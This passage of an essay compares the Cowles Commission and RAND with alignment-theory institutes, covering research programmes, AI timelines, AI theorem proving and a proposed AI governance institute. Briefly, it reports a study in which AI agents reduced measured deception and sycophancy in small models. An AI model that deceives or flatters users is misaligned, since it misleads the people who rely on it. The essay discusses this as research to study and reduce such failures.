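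Marschak's team had found its main econometric results before Cowles signed its contract with RAND in January 1949, so RAND's needs cannot explain them. RAND's needs explain much more of the later work on allocation.

Historians of physics have had a similar argument. In 1985 Paul Forman claimed that military money had changed the content of American electronics research as well as the amount. His critics answered that nobody had shown how the research would have developed without that money. Economics has the same problem, since there is no record of what Koopmans would have studied without a contract.

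### Émigrés and wartime mathematics

Both institutes benefited from a supply of mathematicians that neither could have arranged. The Nazis' purges ruined German mathematics, and in the early 1930s von Neumann, Kurt Gödel and others made Princeton the new centre of the subject. American universities were often antisemitic, so an institute that welcomed Jewish refugees probably faced less competition for them. The war left the University of Chicago's mathematics department with five senior posts to fill, and its new head hired several émigrés, including André Weil. Some of the department's mathematicians worked closely with Cowles. In Princeton, Albert Tucker supervised Nash, Shapley and Gale, who all contributed to the work of RAND or Cowles without either institute having to train them.

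But others had the same luck and did not use it. Princeton's economists were close to von Neumann and to Tucker's students, yet by Shubik's account they could hardly keep from yawning when von Neumann presented his model of economic growth. Nearly everyone's work at the 1949 conference owed something to that model.

### Choosing the people or the programme first

The two institutes' examples lead to conflicting advice. Marschak chose a problem and then looked for a theorist, a mathematician and the other specialists it required. RAND hired able people and let them look for problems.

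Size helps to explain why both approaches worked. Suppose that each researcher picks one of 20 subjects at random. The chance that a particular person has at least one colleague on the same subject is

- 1 − (19/20)⁷, or 30%, in a group of eight
- 1 − (19/20)³⁹, or 86%, in a group of 40
- 1 − (19/20)¹⁹⁹, or more than 99.99%, in a group of 200.

Real people are more sociable than this, but the difference is large. If everyone at a small institute chooses freely, most may end up working alone, as they did at Cowles in the 1930s. RAND was big enough to do without a research programme.

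How well researchers understand the problem also matters. Haavelmo had stated Marschak's problem precisely before the team started work. RAND's programme for a general theory of air warfare was equally ambitious, but nobody could specify what to optimise. A programme also always excludes some work. Marschak turned away Wald's talk on statistics and games. Arrow, by contrast, found his impossibility theorem because Helmer happened to ask him an awkward question.

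This suggests that a small group in alignment theory should have a programme if it has a problem as clear as Haavelmo's. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) comes closest to having such a problem, with its conjecture about beating sampling. Resolution plans to be large enough to let its research directors choose.

### Which causes alignment theory shares

Alignment has plenty of young talent. MATS alone has trained hundreds of fellows, though not all of them work on theory. Freedom is scarcer, because a ten-week fellowship or a six-month grant gives a newcomer little time to explore.

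MIRI is a useful test of the idea that an institute needs to shelter unusual people. From 2017 it had more money than before, believed in fundamental research, felt great urgency and hired unconventional people. Its new programme still failed. Augier and colleagues could fairly answer that MIRI lacked two of their five causes. Its leaders were losing hope, and it had long preferred researchers whose taste in problems matched its own, which limits variety. Secrecy also kept outsiders from contributing. The failure shows that unusual people and a patient institute can produce very little, but it does not refute Augier and colleagues' explanation.

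Alignment theory still lacks a common method. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, Simplex uses computational mechanics, and researchers in agent foundations use logic and decision theory. The groups also disagree about what success would look like. Düppe and Weintraub's history suggests that disagreement about success need not prevent progress if everyone accepts the same standard of proof. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, could provide that standard, although it can't check whether a definition of "agent" or "honest" is a good one.

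No disaster has driven a generation of émigré scholars into alignment theory. The nearest equivalent might be mathematicians who want new problems now that AI can solve many of the old ones. Jacob Tsimerman's move into AI safety is one example, but it is too early to say whether many others will follow.

### How much time there is

Cowles and RAND did not have to finish before a particular date. Alignment theorists might, but forecasts made in 2026 disagree about when.

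| Forecaster | What AI will do | Expected by | Years from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | Match the best experts in every field | 2030 | 4 |
| Ege Erdil, a researcher | Automate work fully | 2040 (median) | 14 |
| Panel of superforecasters | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) | 21 |
| Panel of experts | The same | 2050 (median) | 24 |

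Patel had expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away or more, but changed position in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Erdil gave the 2040 estimate in a debate with other researchers, along with about a 20% chance that AI will improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. The two panels answered the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May, before the year's biggest results in mathematics, and assumed that the milestone would come this century. These people are predicting somewhat different things, but the gap between 2030 and 2050 is too wide for different definitions to explain.

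Marschak's team had its main results by the end of 1946, so four years would have been enough for those, although its book did not appear until 1950. The team had a head start because Haavelmo had circulated the first version of his essay in 1941. RAND's first four years produced some good game theory and a failed study of bombing. The strategic concepts for which RAND is better known took about fifteen years.

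If Patel is right, a new institute probably has time to solve a problem that somebody has already stated well, but not to discover what the problem is. If the panels are right, it has more time than Cowles and RAND needed for their best work. A funder who is unsure could reasonably support both kinds of research. MIRI's leaders were confident that time was short, and they closed their theory team.

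### AI companies as users and employers

The Air Force used RAND's work and for many years had little reason to hire its theorists. That changed in 1961, when McNamara took Hitch and others to the Pentagon. Alignment institutes have faced this competition for staff since they began, because the companies that could use their results can also pay much more.

Institutes still benefit from having users who need their answers. Alfred Cowles had no practical use for most of what his economists discovered, but an AI company can try a promising method on a real model, and the result can show a theorist within months that an assumption is wrong.

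RAND and similar centres had a formal bargain with their users. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they received long-term access to confidential information from the government and industry. In return, they agreed not to make a profit, manufacture products, work for commercial clients or compete for government work. An alignment institute could similarly promise AI companies not to build competing products in exchange for access to unreleased models and training runs. ARC might gain a lot from such access, since it wants to watch structure form while a network trains.

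In his proposal for the Technology Policy Institute, Scott Wallsten warns that research bodies that rely on companies' goodwill tend to drift towards consensus. His example is the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely funded. An institute that loses its access whenever it publishes bad news is in a weak position. RAND could threaten to close because the Air Force had no alternative, whereas the largest AI companies have their own safety researchers.

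### AI that proves theorems

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's community certified it the day after its release (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Mathematicians had known for more than 160 years exactly what they wanted to prove. Alignment theory has few questions that precise, so a better test is whether AI can do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic by asking AI agents to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents reduced all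 ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

The result is striking, but the agents did not have to decide what to work on, because somebody had already named each failure and found a way to measure it. The models were also small, and a method that reduces measured deception in a small model may not reveal why a larger one deceives.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the missing skill in *TASTE*. They showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. *TASTE* estimates that human judges would agree with those labels 77% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near 50%, the score expected from guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

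Even the 60% is weak evidence of good judgement. If each pair counts once, 60% is about 55 correct answers. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would get at least 55 right about 4% of the time, and if ten people did this, the chance that at least one of them got that many would be roughly one in three. Alfred Cowles used the same reasoning when he compared his best forecasters with the luckiest of his imaginary ones.

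### Whether choosing problems is now the scarce skill

If AI can prove what people ask it to prove, people's main contribution may be to ask for the right thing. The history of the two institutes partly supports this view. Haavelmo's major contribution was to explain what economists were estimating, and the algebra came later. Paxson's bombing study failed because of its objective and assumptions, which more computing could not have fixed. The TASTE results also support this view, since the newer models were generally more capable but apparently no better at choosing.

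The experts who labelled the proposals may, however, have been wrong. Most economists of the 1940s would have given low marks to work that later won Nobel prizes, so a model whose ratings differ from those of today's experts could conceivably be more accurate than they are. But its ratings would have to differ in some consistent way, and random guessing would also produce a score near 50%.

Another argument is that choosing problems well matters less when AI can do the research, because researchers can try them all. Suppose 5% of proposed problems are worth solving. A researcher who picks ten at random has a 40% chance of including a good one. With AI, the same researcher could try 100, which would include five good ones on average.

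Somebody must still recognise the good results. Suppose five results in a hundred are good, and a reviewer accepts all five along with one in ten of the worthless ones. The accepted results will then include nine or ten worthless ones, and trying more problems does not improve that ratio. This hardly matters in number theory, because the proof checker rejects every mistake and mathematicians broadly agree about which conjectures are important. In alignment theory, a correct proof may rest on a definition that fails to capture the intended concept, and people may not find out until someone relies on the result.

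Judgement is therefore probably scarcer than proofs in alignment theory, at least for now. People who can tell whether a finished result applies to real AI systems may be as hard to find as people who can choose good problems. A company must also be willing to act on their assessment of the result.

### A RAND for AI governance

Wallsten's proposed institute for AI governance would depend almost entirely on this kind of judgement. He thinks its main contribution would be to state the right questions, such as when international agreements reduce the risks of AI and when they only add costs. He argues that it would not need access to companies' models, just as RAND's strategists did not need enriched uranium to think about deterrence.

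Much of Wallsten's design responds to other institutes' failures. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, so he wants a freestanding institute. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025 and gave it a different mission, so he wants to avoid government control. AI companies and foundations would provide a $250 million endowment that they could never take back. The planned annual budget of $12 million would use 4.8% of the endowment, which is feasible if the investments do well but leaves little margin. He would also put the institute far from Washington and Brussels.

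Like RAND, the proposed institute would choose people first. Its scholars, about fourteen of them, would follow their own interests within a set of broad questions, as they do at the Santa Fe Institute, an independent centre for research on complex systems. But Wallsten worries that without a clear goal, clever people will work on questions that don't matter. He believes RAND avoided this because the aim of preventing a catastrophic war guided all its research. That is hard to reconcile with Rescher's estimate that a quarter of the work had little to do with the military. RAND was large enough to sustain this unrelated work, but an institute with fourteen scholars is closer in size to Marschak's team, which needed a programme.

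Wallsten acknowledges that AI governance involves many governments and thousands of companies, whereas RAND's theorists could usually assume two opponents. Wallsten also concedes that nobody knows whether the same ideas about deterrence would have appeared without RAND, and that AI governance may not be one well-defined problem. If it isn't, standards, markets and piecemeal laws might deal with it better than a grand theory.

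He also proposes that the founders redesign or abandon the institute if, after five years, its research has not demonstrably informed a single policy, regulation or company decision. This is a fair test for policy research but would be a poor one for a theory institute. RAND's satellite report would have passed easily, but Nash's and Shapley's theorems might well have failed.

Wallsten would start with a director and four or five scholars, and raise the endowment during their first two years. Donors could then see whether the scholars had found good questions before giving $250 million. The Santa Fe Institute began similarly, with a summer workshop.
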